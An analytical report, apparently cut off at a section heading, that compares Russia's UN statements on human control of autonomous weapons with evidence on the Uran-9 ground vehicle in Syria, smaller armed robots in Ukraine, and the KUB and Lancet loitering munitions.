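# Russia's use of autonomous weapons in Syria and Ukraine compared with its stated rules on human control

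## What Russia says human control requires

Russia has used weapons with autonomous functions in two wars. In Syria it tested the Uran-9, an armed unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). Against Ukraine it has used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, and later a series of drones and missiles with more onboard software. Over the same years, Russian diplomats have told the United Nations that humans must control such weapons and answer for their use, and that each state may decide how. These statements need a close reading before they can be compared with Russia's conduct, because "human control" in Russia's papers covers measures as far from the battlefield as factory quality checks.

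States hold most of these discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a UN term with no agreed definition. The GGE decides by consensus, so one state can hold up a result. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia said the CCW was the format "best suited" to the subject and that any move elsewhere would be counterproductive. Later that year it voted against a General Assembly resolution on LAWS, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The next CCW review conference is due in Geneva in November 2026.

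### Operators, targeting software and jamming

An operator is the person who steers or supervises a weapon during its mission. Human control is broader and covers the ways people decide, limit, supervise or stop a weapon's use of force. States disagree about how much human control the law requires.

In the most direct form of control, the operator picks a target on a camera feed and steers the weapon into it. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft flown through their onboard cameras, usually work this way. Under supervised control, software does some of the flying or aiming while the operator watches and can break off the attack. Some weapons have no contact with an operator after launch, but a person may still have chosen the target, as when a planner sends a missile to the coordinates of a bridge.

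Accounts of Russian drones often conflate three software functions: target lock, target recognition and autonomous target selection. Target lock follows an object that the operator has already selected. For example, the operator marks a truck on the screen, the software finds the same truck in each new camera image, and the weapon keeps heading for it even if the radio link fails. Target recognition assigns objects in the image to classes such as "tank" or "truck". It may only draw a box on the screen and leave the decision to the operator. In autonomous target selection, the weapon rather than a human chooses which object to attack. The same recognition software can be used for autonomous selection or only to advise an operator, depending on whether a person has to confirm before the weapon attacks.

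Jamming is the main military reason for this autonomy. Radio interference can cut the link between operator and weapon or disrupt satellite navigation, and a drone that depends on either may miss or crash. Target lock avoids this problem for the last stretch of the flight. But it also limits human control, because once the link is lost, an operator who has marked a truck as the target cannot call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside it. The problem is larger for a loitering munition, an expendable drone that flies over an area until a target is found and then dives into it, because it may spend a long time in the air between the launch order and the strike.

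### A definition with very little inside it

Russia's definition of LAWS has changed less than its other formulations. In the 2024 submission, Russia described a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". It used almost the same words in its 2019 working paper on the potential and limits of such weapons, *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений*.

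The final condition excludes most weapons that armies now field. A weapon is outside the definition if an operator marks the target. It is probably also outside if an operator only watches and may intervene, since watching is a form of involvement, though Russia has never said how little involvement would count. Russia treats a commander who orders the mission and then has no further role separately from the operator, so a weapon could have such a commander and still qualify as a LAWS.

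Russia's 2019 definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covers only systems "other than ordnance". The Russian text reads «не являющиеся боеприпасами», and боеприпасы is the general word for munitions, including shells, bombs, rockets and anything else expended in an attack. The ordinary Russian name for a loitering munition, барражирующий боеприпас, contains the same noun. Read literally, the exception would exclude every loitering munition from LAWS, even one that found and chose its own target without contact with a human. This reading is an inference from the wording. Russia did not say in any of its papers to the UN from 2018 to 2025 whether a loitering munition counts as ordnance for this purpose.

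An earlier paper partly supports the opposite reading. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) gives working definitions used by the Russian Defence Ministry, in which an autonomous weapons system is likewise "not a munition". Under an attached note, the definitions do not apply to unguided munitions, munitions controlled by a human operator (such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones), mines or unexploded ordnance. The list does not include munitions that find their own targets, so one could argue that the definitions were meant to exclude only ordinary shells and guided missiles, and that they still cover self-directing munitions. But the note lists exclusions and does not explain the word "munition", and Russia did not repeat it in the later papers. The literal reading, that a self-directing munition is not an autonomous weapons system,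 seems likelier, though there is real doubt.

In both 2018 and 2019, Russia opposed any discussion of unmanned aerial vehicles as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), arguing that they are a particular case of existing, highly automated systems. In a 2018 paper, it also rejected defining LAWS by their ability to identify a target and give the command to strike. It said such a definition would force states to include highly automated weapons that armies already have. In the same paper, it complained that discussion suffered from the lack of any LAWS in operation, so by its own account the category it agreed to discuss was empty.

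A Russian drone with target lock, or even one with autonomous target selection, can therefore fall outside everything Russia has said about LAWS. Those statements alone would leave little to compare with the battlefield. In 2025, however, Russia sent the Secretary-General a paper on artificial intelligence in the military domain that repeats its statements on human control nearly word for word, but applies them to "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies" instead of LAWS. That phrase has no agreed definition either, but it plainly covers a drone that recognises tanks in a camera image, whether or not the drone is called ordnance. *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025) referred the General Assembly's disarmament committee to this paper for Russia's detailed position. The paper is the fairest standard for judging the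 weapons in Ukraine.

### Eight means of control

Since 2019 Russia has held that the control system of autonomous weapons "should provide for intervention", so that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" can change how the weapon operates or deactivate it partly or wholly. This is the strongest sentence in Russia's papers, and the English "should" is milder than the Russian. The Russian original of the 2025 paper, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, uses «должна быть предусмотрена», which is closer to "must".

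The 2024 and 2025 papers each list eight ways in which people can exercise control, and the two lists are the same in substance.

| Means on Russia's list | When people act | Effect on an attack already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reliability and fault tolerance | Design | Fewer malfunctions |
| Limits on types of target | Before launch | Some objects are off limits, if the software can tell them apart |
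| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | Before launch | The search ends at a set time or boundary |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | During the mission | Someone, or something, can change or stop it |
| Testing in realistic conditions | Before fielding | None directly; shows where the weapon fails |
| Admitting only people who have mastered the procedures | Before the mission | Better planning and supervision |
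| Control over production of parts and the whole | Factory | Fewer defects |
| Sorting out rejects, and disposal | Factory and end of service | None |

Only the fourth entry requires that someone be able to act while the weapon is in the air. The limits on target, time and area are set in advance but still restrain the weapon during its flight, and they are the most substantial part of the list for a weapon that has lost its link to its operator. A decently made artillery shell fired by a trained crew would meet the remaining entries. These are sensible practice, but it is hard to see how they would distinguish a weapon under human control from one that is not.

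Two of the entries are unclear in English translation. The 2025 Russian phrase refers to testing in realistic operational conditions, but the English versions say "real operation environment", which a reader could take as permitting trials in combat. In the eighth entry, the Russian word разбраковка means a factory's sorting of good items from defective ones, but the English says "presorting".

Russia has not explained what it means by "or the upper-level control system." In Russian military usage, a "control system" can be a headquarters with people and communications, in which case the phrase means only that a superior may step in where the operator does not. It can also be software that directs a group of drones. Russia could have excluded this second meaning by leaving the phrase out, but the text as written does not rule it out. If it is allowed, one machine supervising another would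 satisfy the requirement with no person present during the attack.

Russia also holds that control can come "by means other than direct control". The Russian sentence is a little more cautious and means roughly that control need not be ensured exclusively by direct steering. Russian has two words for "control". Управление means steering or command, while контроль, the word used in "human control", is closer to checking and oversight, and Russia's own translators rendered it as "monitoring" elsewhere in the same paper. A Russian diplomat who promises human контроль is therefore promising some form of supervision, which does not commit Russia to having a person guide the weapon. Few specialists think direct steering is the only form of control, and a weapon that may search one square kilometre for ten minutes is under tighter human limits than one that may search a province for a day. The Russian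 Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) argues that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make such weapons more predictable and so help them comply with the law.

Optional wording such as "could" is typical of Russia's position, though. Russia introduces the eight means as ways in which control "can" be exercised, and its June 2026 statement listed them among "possible methods". It does not say anywhere how many a state must use, or that any one of them is indispensable. Timely intervention is on this optional list, although the same section of the 2025 paper treats a capacity for intervention as a requirement for the weapon. The two are consistent if the weapon must be designed to allow intervention but a commander need not rely on it in a given mission. Russia has not said whether it means this.

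The most demanding measure Russia mentions is continuous monitoring by the operator, with emergency termination of the mission at the operator's command. Both papers include it later, among steps to reduce risk, rather than in the list. It makes no mention of the "upper-level control system", so a person has to be watching throughout. But Russia offers it only as one of several measures that "could be effective" (2024), at any stage of a weapon's life (2025). Quoting it as Russia's standard therefore overstates the commitment, while citing only the factory checks understates it.

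Read literally, the 2024 text also seems to contradict itself, because a LAWS operates without any involvement of the operator, yet its control system should let an operator intervene. Russia probably means that the weapon does not need anyone to complete its task, but that a person can still interrupt it. If so, the ability to interrupt is of little use unless it survives jamming, which the papers do not discuss.

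### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Many states and campaigners want a common test, usually called "meaningful human control", under which a person should have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be truly theirs. Russia has opposed the term since at least 2018. At first it doubted that anyone could develop criteria for a due level of "significance" in human control over a machine, and concluded that states should rely on their own standards. In its 2024 paper, Russia dismissed the phrase, along with "form and degree of human involvement", as having "no general relation to law" and serving only to politicise the debate. By 2025 Russia also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

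Russia's objection has some merit, because no treaty contains the phrase and its supporters differ on what it would forbid. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is mostly about results and precautions. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take care beforehand. Russia argues that these duties bind people whatever the weapon and need no supplement. But Russia's own terms are no more exact, since "timely" intervention, "adequate" knowledge and "increased" reliability all need a threshold and Russia supplies none. It even objects to "reliability" as a shared standard while putting reliability first among its own means of control. Russia seems to object less to vagueness than to other states measuring its weapons against a common standard, though this is a judgement about motive. Russia would answer that Western states wrote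 the standard to suit themselves.

A further reason is that Russia does not regard the operator as a safeguard in every case. In its papers, it openly argues that autonomous systems can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental and physical state, and their "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The last item conflicts with the view of most advocates of human control, who consider a soldier's moral hesitation worth keeping in an attack.

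Russia identifies who is responsible for a weapon's use rather than specifying a level of control. In the 2024 and 2025 papers, Russia assigns this responsibility to "the official who assigns a mission for them and orders their use". This official needs adequate knowledge of how the weapon works, and decides whether and how to use it. States, developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their own decisions. The wording was broader in 2018, when Russia assigned responsibility to the human who "operates or programs" the system and orders its use. From 2021, that sentence no longer mentions the operator or the programmer.

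The advantage of this approach is that investigators can in principle find out who signed the order. It also fits the way armies already work. The difficulty is that Russia's 2025 paper bases control on all the information available when the decision to use force is made, and that decision may come well before the strike. An operator guiding a drone by hand decides seconds before impact, but for a weapon that searches for its own target, the decision may be the order to launch. The official is then responsible for a strike on an object he never saw, in a place that may have filled with people since the launch. Russia's papers allow this because they require a human to be responsible for the mission but not to choose each target.

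Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, interprets Russia's position in much the same way in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). He writes that Russia lets commanders keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without taking part in every engagement. His phrase "abort authority" is slightly firmer than the Russian texts, in which the power to stop may belong to a system rather than a commander.

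### The Guiding Principles, weapon reviews and the 2022 Concept

The eleven Guiding Principles that the parties to the CCW adopted by consensus in 2019 also allow this flexibility. According to a summary by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the principles state that humanitarian law applies to LAWS, that humans and not machines remain responsible for their use, and that interaction between human and machine should ensure compliance with the law. Most of the text dated from 2018. The British campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the 2019 version added only the third paragraph, which allows human–machine interaction to take various forms and to occur at various stages of a weapon's life. This gives some diplomatic support to Russia's entries on production and testing. The principles do not specify how much a person must do during an attack. In 2025 Russia claimed that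 its legislation "fully provides for" the principles, without citing a law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. These reviews seldom show outsiders what a government believed about a weapon's software before fielding it because, as Russia correctly notes, the article does not prescribe how to carry out a review or require anyone to publish the result.

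Russia relies heavily on this procedure. In 2019 it described a state-wide system of checks on prototypes at every stage of development and again during service, and said these checks confirm that a weapon complies with Article 36 and performs as declared. It opposes a common, compulsory review mechanism but accepts a voluntary exchange of experience. If that description is accurate, an update that gave a drone target recognition halfway through a war should have gone through such a check. Russia's claim about these checks is untested, because none of its UN papers cites a review of a named weapon.

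The document that should matter most for the armed forces is the "Concept" for the development and use of weapons systems with AI technologies, which the Defence Ministry adopted in 2022. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) announced it to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October. Russia's 2025 paper gives the Concept's title and year but does not describe its contents. Mako describes it as internal guidelines for human accountability. *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the ministry treated a "human-in-the-loop" (a person who takes part in the weapon's decisions) as the guiding approach to its research on uncrewed systems. That is stricter than anything Russia has promised at the UN, but it is only an approach to research, and Russia can drop it when jamming makes it hard to keep a person involved.

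### Four questions to put to each weapon

Russia's own statements supply most of what an outsider needs to test its practice.

1. Who chose the target? Russia does not promise that a human will choose each one, but its account of a responsible official means little unless this is known.
2. Who could still stop the attack, and until when? This tests the capacity for intervention, the firmest thing Russia has said.
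3. What limits applied to the type of target, the area and the time?
4. Who assigned the mission and ordered the weapon's use?

The answers can differ within a single strike. If a Lancet's operator marks a gun and then loses the link, the operator is still the answer to the first question, but from that moment no one is the answer to the second. For a drone that searches alone inside a small area on the map, human control depends almost entirely on the answer to the third question. Someone in a Russian headquarters can almost always answer the fourth, but the public rarely sees that answer.

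Evidence on these points comes mainly from people with a stake in them. A manufacturer gains from making a drone sound intelligent, so its brochures and interviews are poor evidence of what the army has in the field, though they do show what the firm wants to sell. These sources are more credible when they go against that interest, as when a designer admits that an operator must still approve the target.

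Footage has a different weakness, because armies and manufacturers publish the strikes that worked. When a video shows a frame closing around a vehicle, either an operator or recognition software may have placed the frame, and the picture often looks the same in both cases. A feed may break up before impact because of jamming, because a hill blocks the signal between the drone and its antenna, or because an editor cut the video.

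Wreckage is harder to stage, but it reveals less about a particular flight than people hope. A powerful processor beside a camera shows that the drone could have run recognition software, but not that the software was installed or that it chose the target. Files recovered from the memory would come much closer to showing either. The radio equipment can be better evidence than the computer. If a well-preserved drone has no means of receiving a signal, nobody could have stopped it after launch, even if its maker claims otherwise.

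Much of what outsiders know about captured Russian weapons comes from GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate. GUR can examine the weapons directly, which few independent researchers can do. It also belongs to a government at war, which has good reason to alarm allies and press for sanctions on the suppliers of foreign chips. Others can check the photographs and part numbers GUR publishes, but its statement that a drone "selects targets independently" is an interpretation until someone outside the war has examined the drone's software or behaviour. News stories and think-tank reports that rely on a GUR announcement do not independently confirm it.

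To show that a weapon selected its own target in a given strike, an investigator would need to know what its software could do, whether it had a link to an operator, and what instructions planners had loaded before launch. Public evidence rarely covers all three. If it covers only the software, the investigator can conclude that the weapon was able to select the target, but not whether it did.

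## The Uran-9 in Syria and afterwards, 2016 to 2025

The Uran-9 is the earliest Russian weapon with enough public evidence to examine these questions. Unveiled in 2016, it is a tracked, uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) about five metres long and weighing 12 tonnes. It has roughly the armament of an infantry fighting vehicle: a 30 mm automatic cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun, four Ataka anti-tank missiles and Shmel rockets, which kill by blast and heat. According to Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia’s modern unmanned ground vehicle*, a full set comprises two Uran-9s, a transporter and a mobile control station.

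The American analyst Samuel Bendett wrote in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that the Uran-9 was designed to let an operator control a single vehicle from up to 3 km away and a team of vehicles from up to 6 km, presumably by relaying the signal from one to the next. The vehicle depended on this signal for everything it did, since the operator drove it, looked through its cameras and fired its weapons remotely.

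### Remote control and advertised autonomy

Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021) quotes Bendett as saying that all public data on the Uran-9's testing "still shows a human operator directing the vehicle". He said that Russian ground robots and drones in general all worked under constant human supervision. Descriptions of the Uran-9 often credited it with more autonomy, usually saying that it could drive to a target and destroy it on its own, but even as advertised it needed a person to choose the target first.

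Some of the confusion comes from loose reporting. Hollings, in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria*, calls the Uran-9 an autonomous vehicle but says a few paragraphs later that an operator controls it from 3 km away. The vehicle also carries equipment to detect, identify and track targets, but this does not necessarily make it autonomous. Crewed tanks have trackers that keep the gun aimed at a target the gunner has chosen, and no public account of the Uran-9's tests describes its equipment choosing a target.

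A report by the British arms company BAE Systems is harder to dismiss. A Spanish analyst posted parts of it on Twitter in 2019, and Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* presented two of its phrases as failings. The Uran-9 had "limited autonomous capabilities" once it lost the signal, and only a "limited ability to detect, identify and engage enemy forces without manual human intervention". But Kohanets's October 2025 article, *From Hype to Humiliation*, gives almost the same words in a list of technical data, where they read as features. It says the vehicle has "some limited ability" to engage without manual human direction.

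The phrase could be a complaint that the vehicle could do little without its operator, or a specification meaning that the Uran-9 had some autonomy in selecting targets, which is more than any account of its tests describes. The second reading can't be ruled out, but BAE's verdict on the vehicle in Syria repeats a Russian researcher's conclusions from the previous year nearly word for word. Its analyst may well therefore have worked from published Russian material, including sales literature, without seeing the vehicle's software.

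### The Syrian results

That researcher was A. P. Anisimov, a senior officer at the Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. He presented the results of the Syrian tests at a conference held on 3–6 April 2018 at a naval academy in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives the most precise figures from his paper.

Among low buildings, operators could control the Uran-9 at an average of only 300–500 m, or 10 to 17 per cent of the 3 km design range. The area within range shrank even more, from about 28 square kilometres to between 0.3 and 0.8, or 1 to 3 per cent of the original. This does not show that the radio was faulty, because houses block radio signals and the 3 km figure probably assumed open country. But the Uran-9 was meant to keep its crew out of the fighting, and the short range forced the crew of the control station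 to come within rifle shot of it.

The link still failed within that distance. Anisimov counted 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Together these lasted at most 197 minutes, with the two long failures accounting for 180. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures, because the published accounts don't give the number of missions or the hours of operation. They also don't give a cause for each failure. Buildings are the most likely explanation for the short ones, but a loss of an hour and a half suggests a breakdown, or a vehicle stuck where no signal could reach it.

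An operator who loses control of the Uran-9 cannot steer it, break off an attack or, probably, see what is in front of its gun. A researcher from Russia's Defence Ministry reported that operators had lost control 19 times, even though the Uran-9 is remotely controlled and far simpler than an autonomous weapon. A year later, Russia began telling the UN that autonomous weapons should allow for human intervention.

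The behaviour programmed for a lost link is the most important safety feature of a weapon that can lose contact with its operator, but the accounts of Anisimov's paper don't describe what the Uran-9 did when this happened. If it stopped and held its fire, losing the link was a military nuisance and not much of a danger to bystanders. It may instead have carried on with its last command, driving forward or firing until something stopped it. BAE's "limited autonomous capabilities" could cover either of these, or a program that drove the vehicle back the way it came. Only Overt Defense mentions "system shutdowns" beyond 300 to 500 m, which would fit the safest case, but it gives no source and may only be paraphrasing the loss of control.

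Other faults affected what the operator could know before firing. Through the cameras and sights, the operator could identify targets at no more than 2 km. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives the expected range as 6 km. The vehicle could fire only when stationary because its weapons and sights were not stabilised to stay steady while it moved. A separate optical station, meant to find enemy sights and observation devices, missed them and produced false signals from objects on the ground and in the air. Such signals take up some of a human operator's time and attention, but they might lead a vehicle that could open fire on its own to kill someone.

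The cannon also fired late six times and failed to fire once. BAE also reported significant delays after an operator gave the command to fire. Whether the delay was in the gun or the link, a person can walk into the line of fire between the decision and the shot. Anisimov also complained that the running gear's rollers and suspension springs gave way and needed frequent repair in the field.

### Anisimov's conclusions and remedies

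In 2018, Anisimov concluded that such vehicles could not perform their tasks in conventional combat and would not do so effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He also doubted whether a distant operator could interpret all the camera and sensor data and respond in time. An operator may have a working link and full authority to stop an attack, but not understand the scene well enough to know that he should.

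In the meantime, he advised commanders to use the vehicles only alongside other troops, preferably just once and from a fixed position, against stationary, well-defended targets. This makes the operator's job easier, because someone has already chosen a target that won't move, such as a bunker, before the vehicle sets off.

For the longer term, Anisimov wanted secure communication channels and better optics, both of which would help the operator. He also wanted automated command and control, and highly autonomous navigation that could work without satellites. Further off, as Bendett summarises the paper, he foresaw robots that operate in swarms and act autonomously when needed. The ministry's own researcher thus responded to the loss of control by proposing both to improve the link and to make the vehicle less dependent on it. Making the vehicle less dependent need not mean letting it choose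 targets, and a UGV that can find its own way home is safer than one that sits in the street with a loaded gun. But Anisimov also listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems of such machines everywhere. A vehicle that chose its own targets after losing its link would have to make that distinction with no operator able to correct a mistake.

His forecast looks too pessimistic for small vehicles. Ukraine says its forces carried out 22,000 missions with ground robots in three months of early 2026, though most of these moved supplies or the wounded. But he has been right so far about robots that fight in place of armoured vehicles, as the Uran-9 was meant to.

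### How far the Syrian evidence goes

All of this comes from a single conference paper, which most people outside Russia know through Defence Blog and Bendett, who added the words "if true". The numbers agree in both accounts. An employee of the Defence Ministry had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing a Russian product, though he may have had a motive to stress its faults. Bendett notes that the ministry had set up research centres partly to make manufacturers meet the army's needs, and a critical test report would help with that. But it would hardly be a reason to invent 17 short failures and two long ones.

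Copying has introduced at least one error. Army Recognition reports that operators controlled the vehicle from only 33 to 54 m away, near high-rise buildings, but Anisimov gave the distance as 300–500 m and described the buildings as low. Since 300–500 m is about 330–550 yards, the shorter distance is probably the same measurement with the unit confused and a digit dropped.

The date of the tests is uncertain too. Army Recognition puts the deployment in May 2017. Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, says the vehicle was used in Syria in 2018, which leaves barely three months before Anisimov described the results. Deputy defence minister Yuri Borisov confirmed the deployment only in the spring of 2018, and Hollings pointed out that no outside observer had noticed it. The one blurry photograph in circulation probably showed an old Syrian T-55 tank.

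It isn't clear that the Uran-9 saw combat in Syria. Defence Blog refers to combat missions, but in Bendett's summary the optical station picked up interference at a "test range". No account identifies an engagement, a target or a casualty. "Tested in Syria" is therefore a safer description than "used in combat in Syria", although Russian officials preferred to suggest combat use.

About a month after Anisimov said that the Uran-9 could not do its job, Borisov told the state news agency RIA Novosti that it had proved itself in Syria. That September, an industry source told the defence publisher Janes that the vehicle had shown "high performance in an operational environment". Keller (2019) bluntly rejected that claim in *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*. Anisimov's account deserves more weight because he gave many measurements, while Borisov and the industry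 source gave none, though officials can still value a vehicle for display when it misses its range target.

Besides the Uran-9, Bendett mentions a trial in Syria of the Soratnik, another armed UGV, in "near-combat conditions", and limited trials of two small robots, the Skarabey and the Sfera. Russia also tested its first loitering munitions in Syria. But for the other ground vehicles, there is nothing comparable to Anisimov's count of lost links.

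### Adoption and disappearance

In January 2019, nine months after the conference, the director of the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov announced that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9. According to the Janes report that Keller cites, the company had meanwhile been working on the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth. These are the right things to fix after such a test, but nobody has published a second set of measurements, so it is impossible to say whether the army adopted a repaired vehicle or the one Anisimov had described. Russia lists testing in realistic conditions among its means of human control, and this test did find the vehicle's faults, but it is not known what the ministry did with the findings.

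Even "adopted" may overstate the Uran-9's status. According to the Janes reporter Cranny-Evans (2021), General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the ground forces, told the army newspaper in October 2021 that the vehicle would enter service during 2022. Large-scale trials that year were to decide how many the army should buy. This would be an odd announcement if the Uran-9 had been in ordinary service since 2019. The 2019 statement probably recorded a formal step that allowed a first order, and the army went on experimenting.

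The Uran-9's best public showing came at the Zapad-2021 exercise that September. Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021) reported the Defence Ministry's claim that Uran-9s had for the first time served in troop formations, and had destroyed the notional enemy's soldiers and armour at 3 to 5 km. In Syria, operators could not identify targets beyond 2 km. The sights may have improved since then, but the ministry's list of weapons used at those distances includes a 7.62 mm machine gun, which is of little use at 3 km. Planners of a scripted exercise also know where the targets are. The claim is therefore little evidence of how well operators could distinguish soldiers from civilians at that range.

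Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and no results from the planned trials have surfaced. Bendett found no Uran-9 in Ukraine up to May 2024. Kohanets, relying on Defence Blog, reported in October 2025 that there was still no verified combat use. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* said in 2026 that the Uran-9 had not appeared at the front. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet that also published Kohanets, has mentioned in passing a deployment of the Uran-9 "in Syria and Ukraine", without a date, place or picture. The mention of Ukraine is very likely a mistake, because thousands of cameras watch this front and any drone crew would want to hit a 12-tonne robot with a cannon.

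The reasons for its absence are easier to guess. In January 2021, before small attack drones became common, a Russian analyst warned that artillery would annihilate vehicles like the Uran-9 in any battle between armoured forces. Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems* that analysts at the Kyiv think tank StateWatch judged the pre-war projects to have been "largely demonstrative".

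### Smaller armed robots in Ukraine

The armed ground robots Russia sent to Ukraine were small and cheap. StateWatch identified 32 Russian models and documented at least 20 of them in use against Ukraine, a count that includes supply vehicles. The most common is the Kuryer ("courier"), a tracked platform that volunteer engineers from Buryatia developed with the support of pro-war bloggers. Bendett puts its basic price at around $11,000.

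The Kuryer's first known assault was in the spring of 2024. A soldier of Russia's 74th motorised rifle brigade wrote that several Kuryers had driven up to Ukrainian trenches and opened fire with machine guns, causing casualties. Footage dated 29 March, possibly of the same attack, shows several Kuryers storming a position until Ukrainian FPV drones destroy them. The soldier's account is a claim by one side in the war. The footage confirms that Kuryers attacked and were destroyed, but it does not show who aimed their guns. Bendett describes the other small UGVs he found in Ukraine at that time as remotely controlled. They include the BRG-1, which can carry a light machine gun.

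Later Russian accounts also describe a human operator. In January 2026 a soldier in a Russian Defence Ministry video listed a grenade launcher and two types of machine gun that fit the Kuryer, and the ministry praised its "remote control" for keeping troops safe. In September the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that a Kuryer with twin machine guns and a remotely aimed sight had shot down several Ukrainian drones. It credited the robot's operator, a special forces soldier with the call sign "Eugene". The kills are unconfirmed, but the newspaper did not claim that the gun aimed itself, even though it had reason to if it wanted to impress its readers.

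Fiorenza, in *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV*, describes Russian videos from April 2026 of an automatic mortar and a North Korean rocket launcher mounted on the Kuryer. Lenta.ru's *Российский штурмовой «Уран-3» начали испытывать* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Izvestia that Russian troops had begun to use the Roy, a UGV with six Shmel launchers. That claim comes from engineers of a Russian volunteer unit, who do not seem to have explained how the operator controls the vehicle.

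The Marker, the Defence Ministry's flagship project for driving by machine vision, had the strongest claim to autonomy of the pre-war vehicles, but there is little evidence that it was used in the war. A volunteer group announced in early 2023 that it would test the Marker in the Donbas, including in a combat scenario with anti-tank weapons, but Bendett found no sign in the following year that the test had taken place. He attributes the general lack of autonomous UGVs partly to the difficulty of training software for such broken and contested ground.

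In Ukraine, as in Syria, the robots' main weakness is the communications link to their operators. Soha's *Robot mặt đất Kurier trong quân đội Nga 'miễn nhiễm'* relayed the boast of a Kuryer operator with the call sign "Raccoon", who said in January 2026 that his satellite connection was immune to jamming and that in clear weather he could drive anywhere. The next month Russian units lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service that many of them had been using. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), which draws on internal Russian military documents, reports that units went back to radio, which hills and jamming interrupt, and tried to extend its range with chains of repeaters and escorting drones. It adds that some units laid fibre-optic cable behind the robot, which can't be jammed but can snap, and that in a few cases a soldier sat on the machine and drove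 it.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* cites a Ukrainian commander who observed in March 2026 that Russian soldiers were walking beside their robots and steering them from handheld consoles. This gives the soldiers very direct control but puts them at high risk of being killed. So far there is little sign that Russia has given its armed ground vehicles software that could operate without a link to an operator. It has mostly kept them away from the fighting. One internal document gives an average of 3 km of driving per robot per week, and Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11* finds that Russian UGVs are largely confined to support behind the front line.

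The number of Russian ground robots is unknown. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compares that claim with the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 3,213 since 2022, which is lower despite covering a longer period. Oryx, a website that counts only losses visible in photographs and videos, had recorded 69 in the spring of 2026.

Russia has made little progress on the same problem in heavy vehicles. In October 2026 it showed the Shturm, a robot tank for city fighting, at an exercise in the Urals. The Shturm must be controlled from a separate crewed vehicle. Specialists quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel said this works only at close to line of sight and that any obstacle cuts the link. Anisimov had reported much the same problem with low buildings eight years earlier.

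### The four questions

If the Uran-9 had real targets at all, its operator almost certainly chose them. Public test data support this, and no account describes the vehicle choosing for itself, though BAE's ambiguous phrase could suggest otherwise. The operator also chooses the targets for the armed Kuryers, judging by Russian soldiers and officials who describe remote aiming as normal.

The Uran-9's operator could stop an attack only while he had a link to the vehicle, and in Syria that link failed 19 times. Once it failed, nobody could stop the attack unless the vehicle stopped by itself. A Kuryer controlled by cable or by a nearby operator is easier to stop than one controlled over a long radio link. Russian accounts do not describe what any of these machines does when it loses its signal.

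No one has published any limits on the type of target the Uran-9 could engage, or on the area or time of its use. The short range of its radio, a defect, happened to keep it within a few hundred metres of its operator. A planner who wanted to limit the area would have to build the limit into the vehicle, so that it still applied after the radio link failed.

It is unknown who assigned the mission and ordered the weapon's use in Syria, or even which unit they belonged to. Russian reports on Ukraine name brigades and call signs, which would give an investigator somewhere to start, but they don't name the officer who gave the order.

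## The KUB and the Lancet under operator guidance, 2019 to mid-2023

Russia's first widely used loitering munitions came from ZALA Aero, a drone maker in Izhevsk that belongs to the Kalashnikov group. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Russian UAV Technology and Loitering Munitions*, Kalashnikov presented a model of the KUB at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2019. The Lancet followed that June at a fair near Moscow.

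The KUB is about 1.2 metres across, carries up to 3 kg and can fly for half an hour. The Lancet has X-shaped wings and comes in two sizes, the 5 kg Lancet-1 with a 1 kg warhead and the 12 kg Lancet-3 with a 3 kg warhead. The two weapons differ more in the operator's role than in size. A Lancet operator watches the target on video and steers the weapon into it, while soldiers could send a KUB to coordinates entered before launch and never see what it hit.

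### Reports from Syria

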